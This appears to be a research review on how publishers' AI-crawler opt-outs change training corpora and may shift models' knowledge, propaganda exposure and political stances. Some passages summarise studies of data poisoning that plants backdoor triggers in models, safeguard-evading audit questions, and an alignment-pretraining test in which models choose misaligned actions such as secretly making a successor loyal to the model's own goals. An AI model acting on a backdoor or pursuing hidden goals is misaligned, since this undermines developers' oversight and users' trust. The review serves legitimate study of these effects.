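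NewsGuard's 35% for August 2025 was up from 18% a year earlier, partly because chatbots had become less likely to decline questions. In 2024 most chatbots declined many questions about news and politics, according to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025), and a chatbot that declines a question can't repeat a false claim in response. In addition, a third of the question types in that audit were deliberate attempts to get around the chatbots' safeguards, which ordinary users seldom make.

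NPR and NewsGuard left out such questions in July 2026. They asked one neutral question and one leading question about each claim, and all six chatbots could search the web. The claims had first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026, so many were probably too recent to be in the models' training data. Every chatbot corrected the false premise when asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had shelled. The chatbots also did better than ordinary search engines. NPR counted a search engine as failing when every relevant result on the first page repeated the falsehood. The AI summaries above search results did worse than both the chatbots and the search engines, and Bing's summaries failed more than half the time.

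*SWARM* (2026) searched for 20 recurring Russian narratives in nine languages, using both neutral and propagandistic wording. About 15% of the pages it sampled came from sites on a blocklist of Russian propaganda. NPR found that chatbots cited state-aligned outlets about as often as search engines linked to such outlets, so the chatbots' advantage must come largely from how they handle what they find.

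### State broadcasters in FineWeb

The clearest evidence that opt-outs shift a corpus towards government-controlled news comes from official state media. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, extracted every state-media page from FineWeb and divided the outlets into independent ones, such as the BBC, and controlled ones, such as RT. Controlled outlets supplied 39% of the English state-media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. These figures exclude the Pravda sites, which are not official outlets.

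Much of that rise came after AI opt-outs began. The controlled share was about 70% at the end of 2023, 81% in early 2024 and 91% by spring 2025. Li and colleagues attribute the recent shift to opt-outs because the number of independent pages fell several-fold while the number of controlled pages changed much less. They infer this from the page counts, not from the broadcasters' robots.txt files. Most of the independent pages come from a handful of big public broadcasters, so a few decisions to opt out could have had a large effect.

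The corpus as a whole hardly became more propagandistic. State media, controlled and independent together, fell from 0.36% of its pages in 2013 to 0.19% in 2025. Controlled outlets rose from about 0.14% of all pages to 0.18%, while independent ones fell from 0.22% to 0.01%. These figures depend partly on how outlets are labeled. The largest group of "controlled" English pages comes from the United States, because the database that Li and colleagues used reclassified Voice of America and its sister stations in 2025. With the 2022 labels, the controlled share still rises, from 33% to 82%.

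In some smaller languages, state media make up a much larger share of the web. They supply 7.8% of the Belarusian pages in FineWeb's multilingual companion and 17.8% of the Uyghur ones, and most of those pages come from controlled outlets. Li and colleagues also had four old models, including GPT-4o, look up state media before answering questions about disputed territories. The models' answers moved towards the claims of the country whose media they looked up. When they had access to media from all the countries involved, their answers were more consistent across languages but no more accurate.

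### Do opt-outs help propagandists?

No study has tested whether opt-outs by reliable outlets make campaigns like Pravda's more effective. Indirect evidence suggests that the opt-outs help these campaigns a little, mostly with obscure claims.

Experiments confirm that modest amounts of text can change a model. Waight and colleagues gave a small open model extra training on news scripted by the Chinese state, and its answers in Chinese became more favourable to the government. Other Chinese news about the same events had a weaker effect. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that a small number of planted documents could give a model a backdoor, which makes it misbehave in response to a particular trigger. The number needed stayed roughly constant as the models and their training data grew.

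DFRLab cites the backdoor result as a reason to worry about Pravda, but the result transfers poorly to news. A backdoor's trigger can be a phrase that appears nowhere else, so no other text contradicts what the model learns about it. Accurate reports do contradict false claims about Ukraine, and opt-outs could matter by keeping those reports out of the training data. Suppose Common Crawl would otherwise collect 40 pages that repeat a claim and ten that debunk it. If five of the ten are on sites that blocked CCBot before publishing them, and none of the 40 are, the ratio of false to accurate pages rises from 4:1 to 8:1. Thousands of accurate pages would remain for a famous claim, but a single fact-checker's block might remove the only correction of an obscure one.

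Fact-checks seem to be worth including in training data. NPR reports that Morgan Wack, who studies digital persuasion at the University of Zurich, and other researchers found that fact-checks may greatly improve a model's answers about the claims they cover. Large developers can license such articles. DFRLab expects the risk to be greater for open models and smaller companies, which also tend to filter their data less.

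Live search is less exposed than training, because many publishers that refuse training still allow AI search crawlers. If reliable outlets blocked search crawlers too, chatbots would run into more of the gaps that Alyukov and colleagues describe. Wack's working paper, also cited by NPR, found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when reliable sources are scarce and questionable ones are plentiful.

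A direct test of the training route would be fairly simple. Researchers could train two small models on the same corpus, including the same Pravda articles, but leave the outlets that block CCBot out of one model's training data. They could then compare the models' answers with live search switched off.

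## What models lose when opt-outs are honoured

Researchers in Switzerland have already run a similar test, though of general knowledge instead of propaganda. For *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Dongyang Fan and colleagues trained small models with and without the text of sites that block AI crawlers, then compared what the models knew. They call the difference in performance the data compliance gap. On most of their tests, it was too small to distinguish from noise. Medicine showed the clearest loss, but the tests could hardly have detected some of the most likely losses, such as knowledge of local news.

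### One corpus with the blocked sites and one without

Fan and colleagues began with FineWeb-Edu, the educational part of FineWeb. Using sites' robots.txt files from January 2025, they removed any page closed to all robots or to at least one listed AI crawler, such as GPTBot, ClaudeBot or CCBot. They applied these rules retroactively, even to pages CCBot had collected in 2015. The filtering removed 8% of the tokens. News articles and pages about science and technology made up a smaller share of the remaining corpus, and personal blogs made up a larger share.

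The researchers trained one model on each version. Each model had 1.5 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and was trained on 100 billion tokens, about 2% of the corpus. Both versions had more than enough text, so the experiment measures the effect of training on different pages rather than fewer. For a third model, the researchers also removed 1,158 news publishers, whether or not they blocked any crawlers, which took out about another 4%.

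| Test (score in %) | All sites | Without blocked sites | Also without news publishers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten general tests | 42.5 | 42.8 | 42.6 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 32.0 | 32.0 | 31.8 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 34.1 | 32.8 | 35.1 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 20.8 | 20.2 | 20.6 |
| Winogrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 52.2 | 57.5 | 55.2 |

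(The ten scores published for the third model actually average 42.75.)

Scores on single tests were much noisier than the averages suggest. The Winogrande score rose by more than five points when the researchers removed the blocked sites, and it's hard to see how training on the BBC or WebMD could make a model that much worse at working out what pronouns refer to. Without Winogrande, the order reverses, and the model trained on everything averages 41.4, against 41.1 for the model trained without the blocked sites.

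Several scores are also close to what guessing would produce, which is 50% on Winogrande, 25% on MMLU and 20% on CommonsenseQA. Models scoring near those levels have little knowledge to lose on these tests. The results make a large loss of general ability unlikely at this scale, but a loss of a point or so could easily go undetected.

### Tables, altered facts and medicine

Fan and colleagues found clearer gaps on Pinocchio, a test that sorts factual questions by kind. The model trained without the blocked sites did worse on facts that Wikipedia presents in tables, lists or databases. It was also worse at resisting claims that people had altered to fool a model. The researchers guess, plausibly, that scientific and medical pages contain many tables and that newspapers help a model to recognise false claims. The gaps on Pinocchio were smaller in models trained for longer.

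To study individual subjects, the researchers used a method that needs less computing power. They took a model trained without the blocked sites, added some of those sites for the last stretch of training, and compared it with a model that finished training without them. The table shows the score without the added sites, then with them.

| Test | Sites put back | 100 billion tokens in all | 1.7 trillion tokens in all |
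|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA (biomedical research) | Medical | 57.4 → 57.0 | 61.4 → 63.0 |
| Pinocchio, health and science | Medical | 41.5 → 42.1 | 44.5 → 46.9 |
| Reuters-QA (news since October 2021) | News | 52.9 → 52.5 | 65.1 → 64.6 |
| SciQ (science textbooks) | Maths and science | 88.4 → 89.0 | 90.0 → 90.0 |

Nine medical sites went back in, among them WebMD, Healthline and the journals of the American Medical Association. After the longer training, they raised the PubMedQA score by 1.6 points. All the published PubMedQA scores are multiples of 0.2, which fits a test of 500 questions, so the gain is about eight more right answers. That alone would be thin evidence. But putting back news or maths sites moved the same score by only 0.2 points, and the other medical test rose by 2.4. A real loss in medicine is therefore more likely than not, though probably a modest one. (Putting back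 the maths and science sites also raised that second score, by 1.1 points, so not all of the 2.4 need come from medical text.)

The news result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model saw very little news. The medical sites held around 10 billion tokens and the ten news sites only about 1 billion. The researchers mixed both into a 4.5-trillion-token corpus in their natural proportions, so in the last 100 billion tokens of training, the model would have read roughly 220 million tokens of medical text and 22 million of news. Reuters wasn't among the ten news sites, so the restored pages could help with Reuters-QA only where another outlet had covered the same event.

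In a related experiment, a much deeper cut in specialist text also reduced accuracy only slightly. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) compares a model fine-tuned on 2,657 research articles with one fine-tuned on only the 1,431 that had permissive licences, which was 1.2 percentage points less accurate. The result applies only loosely to crawler opt-outs, because licences and crawler blocks exclude different articles and fine-tuning adds to a model that has already learned a great deal.

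### Questions from the *New York Times*

Fan and colleagues also tested for knowledge from one blocked newspaper. They sampled 12,800 *New York Times* articles and had the model DeepSeek-R1 write 1,000 four-choice questions about them, so guessing would score 25%. The model trained on everything answered 28.9% correctly. The model trained without blocked sites got 27.5%, and the one trained without any of the news publishers got 27.3%.

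The researchers count a difference of 14 questions in 1,000 as a loss of specific knowledge. The difference is in the expected direction, but chance could easily produce one that large. After 1.7 trillion tokens, a model never trained on the blocked sites scored 30.2%, and one trained on the blocked news sites at the end scored 30.1%.

The questions may also be a poor measure of what only the *Times* reported. DeepSeek-R1 answered 91.7% of them without being given the articles, and GPT-4o answered 89.8%. Perhaps these much larger models were trained on the articles or copies of them, or perhaps a well-informed reader can work out most of the answers without the newspaper.

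Leaving out the blocked sites made the small model slightly less likely to repeat the newspaper's own words, which is a benefit for a publisher worried about copying. When the model had to pick the original continuation of a passage from four versions, it chose correctly 48.6% of the time, compared with 50.6% for the model trained on everything.

### Copies on other sites

The losses are probably so small largely because other sites republish text from the blocked ones. Fan and colleagues searched both versions of the corpus for documents that shared a run of 50 words with pages from three blocked sites.

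| Blocked site | Matching documents, full corpus | Matching documents, filtered corpus | Share that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| nytimes.com | 0.354% | 0.267% | 75% |
| medicalxpress.com | 0.702% | 0.637% | 91% |
| stackexchange.com | 0.539% | 0.348% | 65% |

Filtering out the *Times* reduced the share of documents containing a passage that matched its articles by only a quarter, because other sites had copied some of its text. A personal blog, for example, had reposted an article about a quantum computing laboratory that Google was setting up with a NASA-linked corporation. Medical Xpress is even easier to replace, since much of its text comes from elsewhere. Its report on a blood test for chronic fatigue syndrome came from Stanford's medical school, and an Australian health education site carried the same text.

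These percentages overstate how much of a site survives. One shared passage counts as a match, so a *Times* article can match a blog that quotes only one paragraph of it. Most of the remaining Stack Exchange matches are passages that both pages took from someone else, such as the closing lines of Poe's "The Raven". Most of the answers that Stack Exchange users wrote themselves have no copy.

A model can also learn a fact from pages that never state it. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026), researchers trained an English model further on Persian text after deleting certain sentences. When they deleted only sentences that mentioned both the subject of a fact and the answer, the model still scored 30.1% on one set of difficult questions. When they deleted every sentence that named the subject, it scored 24.4%, about the same as before any Persian training.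 Deleting a similar amount of text while leaving the evidence in place made almost no difference.

A block on one newspaper is much closer to the milder deletion. It removes some direct statements of a fact but leaves whatever other sites wrote about the same people and places. Other sites will have written a vast amount about a prime minister, but they may have written nothing about a town councillor.

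### Apertus, a large model trained without the blocked sites

Three of the researchers who studied the data compliance gap also led Apertus, a Swiss project to build large models from open data, so they had a practical interest in how much honouring opt-outs would affect a model. ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss supercomputing centre CSCS released the first two Apertus models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, in September 2025. Both were trained on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,800 languages.

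In *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) applied the opt-outs by first ranking web domains by how much text each supplied to FineWeb and to FineWeb-2, its multilingual companion, and taking the top million from each. They fetched the robots.txt file of every domain they could still reach in January 2025. If a site blocked any AI crawler on their list, they deleted the blocked pages from every crawl between 2013 and 2024. They treated sites with no available file as open to crawling.

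| Corpus | Tokens before | Tokens after | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu (English) | 4.9 trillion | 4.5 trillion | 8% |
| FineWeb-2 (other languages) | 47 trillion | 45 trillion | 4% |

Most of the multilingual loss fell on large European languages, perhaps partly because of which sites the team checked. A newspaper can be one of the biggest sources in a small language and still hold too little text to reach the top million, so the filter would have missed its block.

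Hernández-Cano and colleagues, like Longpre and colleagues in their audit, counted a block on any one company's crawler as a refusal. Among the removed English documents, apparently in a sample, GPTBot was blocked on 82%, CCBot on 64%, ClaudeBot on 44% and Meta's training crawler on 18%. If each company honoured only blocks on its own crawler, OpenAI would still lose about four fifths of these documents, and Meta less than a fifth.

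How developers treat sites whose preferences are unknown matters even more. In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) applied the opt-outs to MINT-1T, a collection of web pages with images. Deleting sites known to refuse removed about 2% of the collection, whereas keeping only sites that appear in the project's robots.txt database would have removed about 96%. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026) describes a more cautious approach for a Dutch corpus, which uses only the permissively licensed parts of Common Crawl because robots.txt may not capture every valid opt-out and no available tool reliably finds the others. The small losses measured so far therefore apply only to developers who assume that a site consents unless its robots.txt file refuses.

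### How Apertus compares with similar models

Hernández-Cano and colleagues tested Apertus and other models on the same benchmarks before any post-training. The last column shows results on INCLUDE, which tests regional knowledge in 44 languages.

| Model | Parameters | General language tests | MMLU | INCLUDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | 8 billion | 65.8 | 61.6 | 54.8 |
| OLMo 2 | 7 billion | 64.0 | 60.5 | 33.8 |
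| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 65.4 | 63.4 | 48.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 billion | 64.4 | 71.9 | 53.9 |
| Apertus | 70 billion | 67.5 | 65.2 | 57.0 |
| OLMo 2 | 32 billion | 67.7 | 71.9 | 50.6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 70 billion | 67.3 | 75.9 | 64.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 72 billion | 69.8 | 83.3 | 69.7 |

The smaller Apertus performs about as well as other models of its size, except on MMLU, where Qwen scores far higher. The larger Apertus is far behind on MMLU, scoring below even OLMo 2, which is also fully open and has less than half as many parameters.

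The missing websites don't explain this pattern very well, because both Apertus models went without the same sites and the smaller one nearly matches Llama. The larger Apertus model scored only 3.6 points higher on MMLU than the smaller one, compared with a 12.5-point gain for Llama. A larger model can absorb more rare facts, so missing text might hurt it more, but a gap of that size probably has another cause. Hernández-Cano and colleagues suspected that they had set the learning rate (how far each training step adjusts the model) too low for the 70-billion-parameter model. When Xu and colleagues continued its training for version 1.5, doubling the peak rate worked better in their trials, which supports that suspicion.

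The models also differ in almost everything else, including their languages, the quality of their text and how long they trained. About 40% of Apertus's training text isn't English, which helps it on INCLUDE and presumably lowers its scores somewhat on English exams. The comparison shows that developers can honour opt-outs and still build a competitive small model, but not how much performance they lose by doing so.

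Users of Apertus suspect that honouring opt-outs weakens the model. In Ibrahim (2026), *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, which adapted Apertus for Southeast Asian languages, says that going without some data affects performance. An engineer at Artificialy, a Swiss company that works with the model, estimates that the first version was about two years behind the best American models at launch. Both are judging the whole model, not the effect of the missing sites. Version 1.5, which CSCS (2026) announced in July, improved on nearly every test even though its developers still honoured opt-outs retroactively, so at least part of the original shortfall had other causes.

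Training a second version of Apertus with the blocked sites included would isolate what the model lost by honouring opt-outs. Based on the project's own estimate of its computing, the 70-billion-parameter model took roughly 7,500 times as much as one of Fan's small models, which helps explain why nobody seems to have repeated the experiment at a larger scale. Another group could run a version of the test with less computing by taking one of the intermediate copies the Apertus team has published, from late in training, and finishing it twice, once with the blocked sites restored.

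### Norwegian newspapers and books

The largest measured effect of publishers' text comes from Norway, where the government wanted evidence for a scheme to pay authors. Publishers there must deposit their work at the National Library, which has digitised almost every book in Norwegian and about 85% of the country's newspapers. For *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models*, De la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues (2024) used this material with the publishers' agreement. They trained 7-billion-parameter models with and without it and tested them on 28 tasks in Norwegian.

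| Text added to the basic corpus | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| All protected books and newspapers | +6.7% |
| Non-fiction books and newspapers | +6.5% |
| Newspapers only | +6.4% |
| Non-fiction books only | +3.2% |
| Fiction only | −1.4% |

Newspapers alone brought nearly the whole benefit, whereas removing them in Fan's experiment changed almost nothing. Part of the difference comes from the design. The models in the lower four rows were trained for 10,000 more steps than the basic model they were compared with, which may explain some of their gain. But the fiction model also had the extra steps and got worse, so more training doesn't explain everything.

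The amount of text probably matters more. The basic corpus had 40 billion words and the newspapers added 9 billion, while the news left out of Fan's third model made up only about 4% of a very large English corpus. Much of the Norwegian material also came from print archives or from behind paywalls, so the basic corpus had fewer substitutes for it. The tests were also in Norwegian, and the web has far less text in Norwegian than in English.

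The benefit nearly disappeared when de la Rosa and colleagues started from Mistral 7B, which had already been trained on a large and mostly English corpus. They suggest that Mistral may have been trained on so much text that more added little, or that its undisclosed training data may have included similar material. Training on example instructions also narrowed the gap. A developer who adds Norwegian to an existing model would therefore lose less by going without newspapers than one who trains a model from scratch.

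After seeing the results, some rights-holders opted out of the project, objecting to the use of newspapers that the researchers had counted as free to share. The team removed about a billion words, 2.5% of the basic corpus, and trained new models, which performed as well as the old ones. So a small withdrawal made no visible difference even in Norwegian, although the whole newspaper archive had improved performance by several per cent.

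### What the benchmarks would miss

Benchmark questions mostly concern facts that many people have written about, which remain available in copies when some sites opt out. At least one benchmark also deliberately excludes blocked sources. SimpleQA, which OpenAI published in 2024, asks for obscure facts such as how many games a certain basketball player appeared in for his college team in one season. When Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) at Google made a cleaner version, *SimpleQA Verified*, they dropped the questions whose sources had opted out of AI use by Google, OpenAI or Anthropic, because only a few websites might hold the answers. That removed the 809 of 2,664 questions most likely to reveal what models lose from opt-outs.

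Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 54.4% before Haas and colleagues removed the questions based on opted-out sites and 55.0% afterwards, which implies a score of about 53% on the removed questions. It answered those questions almost as accurately as the rest. This may be because other sites carry the same facts, or because Google collected the original pages before their owners opted out.

An average score can hide the complete loss of a local subject. Suppose that 20 of a test's 1,000 four-choice questions concern events that only blocked newspapers reported. A model trained on those newspapers answers 12 of the 20 correctly, and one trained without them gets five right by guessing. The second model's overall score is only 0.7 points lower, which is well within the noise. A test written from the archives of local papers would show the difference clearly.

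Recent facts pose a different problem because both of Fan's corpora lack many of them. If a newspaper blocked CCBot in autumn 2023, its 2024 articles are missing from the "full" corpus as well as the filtered one. The two corpora differ in older pages, and in newer pages from sites that admit CCBot but block some other AI crawler. The data compliance gap therefore mostly measures what a model loses when developers delete text they already hold, and gives little evidence of what it loses when CCBot never collected the articles.

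Nor did the questions about current affairs depend much on newspapers. Fan and colleagues saw no drop on Pinocchio's questions about changing facts or about political claims, even with all 1,158 news publishers gone. But the first set comes from edits to Wikipedia and the second from PolitiFact, a fact-checking site that mostly examines prominent claims. Neither would reveal that a model had missed a school closure in Ohio. (Nor do any of these tests measure political stance, which could shift while factual scores stay the same.)

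Blocking has also spread since January 2025. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found that reputable news sites were still adding crawlers to their blocklists that spring. Fan's third model suggests that even a complete withdrawal by news publishers would barely change general test scores, as long as the copies remain. Many of those copies are on blogs and small sites, so they could also become unavailable if hosting companies start blocking AI crawlers by default.

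## From training text to political stances and values

Fan and colleagues measured what small models know with and without the blocked sites, but not which political views the models express. Opt-outs could tilt those views too if moderate and reliable outlets leave the corpus, the remaining text becomes more partisan, models learn its slant, and post-training doesn't remove it. The shift in FineWeb supports the first condition, but the evidence for the others is weaker. Experiments show that a large, concentrated dose of text can change a model's answers, but nobody has shown this for a change as small as the one opt-outs cause. Post-training also changes political answers a lot, so it could remove the slant.

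### Left- and right-leaning text in three corpora

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Tanise Ceron and colleagues examined the training data of three open models, OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. They chose these models because their corpora are public and don't overlap. They randomly sampled each dataset, or took nearly all of it if it was small, and kept only English text. They then used two mid-sized language models to label each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, which covers everything without a clear political slant, including recipes and football reports.

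| Dataset | Used for | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left documents per right document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3, pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | OLMo 3, end of pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Example answers | OLMo 3, post-training | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.29 |
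| Preferred and rejected answers | OLMo 3, post-training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.47 |

Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in every dataset, and by the widest margin in the post-training data. The true margins may be wider, because the classifier found 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones when tested on 2,923 news articles that people had already labelled. Ceron and colleagues also counted articles by the known leaning of the outlet, a method that doesn't depend on the classifier, and found the same imbalance in Dolma 3, Dolmino 3 and RefinedWeb.

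Opt-outs would probably narrow this lead without reversing it. RefinedWeb dates from before OpenAI announced GPTBot, so it can serve as a baseline. If its left-leaning documents disappeared at 19.6% and its right-leaning documents at 4.1%, the rates at which MBFC's left- and right-leaning outlets block GPTBot, the ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents would fall from 2.27 to 1.90 (2.27 × 0.804 ÷ 0.959). Blocking rates based on audiences are nearly equal on the left and right, so using them instead would leave the ratio near 2.27. The ratio would fall to about 1 only in the extreme case where every left-leaning document came from an outlet that MBFC calls neutral, since those outlets block the most.

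A ratio of 1.90 is well within the range of these four pretraining datasets, so the models trained on them give a rough idea of how much such a change matters.

### A correlation of 0.88 on eight issues

To measure the models' politics, Ceron and colleagues used 239 statements from websites that help voters in seven European countries choose a party. One statement is that childcare should be free for all parents at least three days a week. The researchers put each statement to a model in 72 wordings, 30 times each, and sorted the answers into eight policy issues, such as expanded social welfare and restrictive migration policy. A model that always supports a policy scores 1 on that issue, and one that always opposes it scores −1.

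They scored the training data on the same scale, using another language model to decide whether each political document supported or opposed a policy. If 300 documents support a policy and 100 oppose it, the training data scores 0.5 ((300 − 100) ÷ 400).

The two sets of scores matched closely, with an average correlation of 0.88 across seven model-dataset pairs. The scores of OLMo 3's base model, the version before any post-training, already had a correlation of 0.92 with those of Dolma 3. After the first stage of post-training, the model's scores had a correlation of 0.96 with those of the example answers used in that stage.

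Each of these correlations rests on only eight points, one per issue. With so few points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.71 to be statistically significant, and Pythia's 0.66 doesn't. Its true value could plausibly be anywhere from −0.09 to 0.93, partly because Pythia gave so many invalid answers. Five of the seven pairings come from OLMo 3, so the average mostly describes that model.

A more basic problem is that the pretraining datasets contain very similar stances, with an average correlation of 0.96, so Falcon 2's answers would probably match OLMo 3's corpus about as well as its own. The study shows that models tend to favour the policies favoured in web text. It can't show that a model trained on a different mix would favour different policies, because none of the three had a very different mix. Ceron and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation between models' stances and their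 training data doesn't establish causation.

Different teams filtered these corpora in different ways, but the text still leaned the same way on each of the eight issues. The strength of the stance varied. The Pile and RefinedWeb differed significantly from OLMo 3's pretraining data on foreign policy and on liberal economic policy, where one pair's stance was roughly twice as strong as the other's. If opt-outs change the mix of text less than these teams' choices did, they too will most likely affect how strongly the corpus leans on a few issues.

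*Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (2025) compares OLMo's views on 32 US Supreme Court cases with documents about those cases. Ceron and colleagues cite it as finding a strong correlation with training data. The paper found no significant correlation with the post-training data, but this is weak evidence against an effect, because one post-training dataset had relevant documents for only 15 of the cases and the other for ten.

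### Experiments that change the text

To find out whether training text causes a model's stance, researchers have to change the text and keep everything else the same. Feng and colleagues did early work of this kind in 2023, using left- and right-leaning training data. Ceron and colleagues cite that work among several studies that shifted a model's politics slightly, for example by making it less left-leaning.

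The most thorough recent experiment studied Chinese state media. Waight and colleagues gave copies of Llama 2 13B, an open model trained on little Chinese text, extra pretraining on three kinds of document: news scripted by the Chinese government, other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, and a random sample of Chinese web pages. They then gave every copy ordinary post-training in English and asked it 144 questions about China's leaders and institutions.

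After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave answers in Chinese that were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The original model answered yes when asked whether China is an autocracy, and so did the copy trained on 64,000 ordinary web pages. The answer from the copy trained on 64,000 scripted articles described China as "a democratic country". The effect was strongest in Chinese and spread to languages with similar writing systems, especially Japanese.

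The scripted articles changed the model's stance, and English post-training didn't reverse the change. But opt-outs change a corpus much less drastically. The scripted articles were all added late in training, on a single subject, in a language the model hardly knew. When the BBC blocks crawlers, the corpus loses text on thousands of subjects, in a language with trillions of other tokens.

Waight and colleagues expect such influence to be strongest where a language is scarce in the training data and spoken mostly in one country. They asked commercial models about the governments of 37 countries whose languages are spoken mostly within their borders, using both English and the local language. Where the press was less free, the local-language answers tended to be more favourable than the English ones. This comparison fits the experiment but is only correlational, since these countries differ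 in much besides press freedom. It also suggests that opt-outs could matter most in languages that are scarce in the training data and spoken mostly in one country, because the mix of training text could change a great deal if the few independent newspapers block crawlers while the state broadcaster does not.

### How far post-training moves political answers

Post-training may matter more than any of this. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) asked three models policy questions from a large survey of American voters, before and after post-training. They placed the answers on a scale where the average strong Democrat scores about −3 and the average strong Republican about +4.

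| Model | Shift to the left, 2022 questions | Shift to the left, 2024 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.4 points | 3.0 points |
| Falcon 3 | 2.9 points | 2.4 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.0 point | 1.6 points |

After post-training, all three models scored near −2.75 on the 2022 questions. The base models must therefore have ranged from about +0.6 (Qwen) to −1.7 (Llama), and post-training closed nearly all of that gap. These models came from three developers and were trained on different corpora, so post-training could presumably also hide the much smaller difference between a corpus with the blocked newspapers and one without them.

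Base models are hard to question because they have learned to continue text, not to answer. The researchers dropped a fourth model, Mistral Nemo, because its base version picked whichever option came first. The other three mostly gave the same answers when the options were reordered, so option order doesn't explain why they scored near the political centre. However, their answers were a nearly even mix of liberal and conservative positions.

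Aldahoul and colleagues conclude that pretraining data isn't the main source of the models' partisan lean, while Ceron and colleagues find the pattern already present in most base models. Both can be right, because a correlation doesn't measure how strong the stances are. If a base model's stances on all eight issues were a quarter as strong as the finished model's, both versions would correlate equally well with the corpus, but the base model would look almost neutral on a questionnaire. On this reading, pretraining gives the model a slight lean and post-training strengthens it. OLMo 3's post-training data would contribute to this, because its majority of left-leaning documents is much larger than in the pretraining data.

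The same base model can also take different stances depending on its post-training data. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained four base models separately on two popular sets of example answers and tracked their stances on 11 topics. Training on WildChat, a set of real conversations with ChatGPT, raised the smallest Llama model's probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38, with nearly all of the change in the first tenth of training. Training on Alpaca, a set of machine-written tasks, left that probability almost unchanged and raised the probability of an answer supporting immigration by 0.15.

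Developers usually follow this stage with preference optimisation, which trains a model towards answers that people or other models preferred. Bhatia and colleagues found that it rarely changes a model's values, because the preferred and rejected answers in standard datasets express similar values. This slightly understates how often values changed, since two of the three methods they tested raised the probability of a supportive answer on climate change, by 0.20 and 0.27. They didn't vary the pretraining text, so they can't say how much of the final stance came from it.

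*A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) reports that prompt wording and light fine-tuning each had significant effects on models' scores on a widely used political quiz. *Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and colleagues, 2025) used a test based on the German federal election and found that larger models leaned further left and that the language of the question changed the result. This variation makes any effect of opt-outs hard to detect by comparing finished chatbots.

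Companies and governments can also influence a model's political answers directly. In 2025, xAI acknowledged that a change to the software behind its chatbot Grok had steered it towards a particular political topic, as Waight and colleagues recount. Chinese regulations require companies to restrict politically sensitive content in their models, according to *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*. Such rules apply whatever the training text contains. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* points out that a developer's home region affects its training data, languages and moderation policies all together, so outsiders can't easily tell which of them produced a given answer.

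### Pretraining text about AI

The best controlled evidence on whether pretraining has lasting effects comes from research on how AI systems behave rather than on politics. Researchers call a model aligned if it acts as its developers and users intend. The web is full of stories, news and research about AIs that deceive people or seize power, and some researchers worry that models learn from this text how an AI is expected to act.

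Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on about 550 billion tokens each. They trained one on ordinary web text. For another, they removed most discussion of AI, which meant replacing 9.3% of the main pretraining data with other web text. They trained the remaining two on ordinary text plus synthetic documents about AIs, which made up about 1% of the total. The AIs behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

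The researchers then gave each model thousands of scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it faithful to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the model's own. The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned action. The researchers wrote synthetic documents about situations like those in the first set of questions, but wrote none for the second set.

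| Pretraining text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added stories of AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Added stories of AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

(Choosing at random would give 50%, so the first model's 45% is closer to indifference than to malice.)

All four models then went through the same post-training. With a system prompt asking for helpful, harmless and honest behaviour, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on text about well-behaved AIs. After post-training, the model trained on bad examples throughout pretraining behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text, perhaps because a model that has learned to recognise bad behaviour is easier to train out of it. But when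 the researchers added bad examples only near the end of pretraining, some of the harm lasted through post-training.

Removing the discussion of AI is the closest of these changes to an opt-out. It affected about the same share of the text as honouring opt-outs removed from FineWeb-Edu, and it lowered the rate of misaligned choices by 14 to 18 percentage points. But it removed nearly all the text on one subject, whereas opt-outs remove a little from thousands of subjects. Nobody has measured how often sites that publish text about AI block crawlers, so it is unknown whether opt-outs make that text more or less gloomy.

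The experiment also shows that a developer can compensate with a small amount of text. Adding 1% of new text had a far larger effect than removing 9%. It worked even when the researchers added the documents only in the last 1% of base-model training. The misalignment rate after post-training was then 15.2%, compared with 13.2% when the documents were included throughout. A developer worried about a tilted corpus could write the missing text itself, at least for general attitudes, but it couldn't write the missing reporting.

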